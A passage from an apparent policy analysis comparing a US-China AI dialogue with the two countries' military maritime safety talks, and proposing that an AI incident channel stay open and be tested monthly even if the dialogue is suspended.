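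The two countries' naval talks may be a better comparison, since they deal with frequent close encounters between forces that do watch each other. The latest meeting, held in Shanghai the same week as the Shenzhen summit, reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But Beijing suspended these talks in August 2022 after then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

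The AI dialogue could stop in the same way, and a tariff dispute might be enough to stop it because it is part of the trade consultations. The two governments could agree in writing to keep the incident channel open even when the dialogue is suspended, and test it monthly with a message that has no political content.
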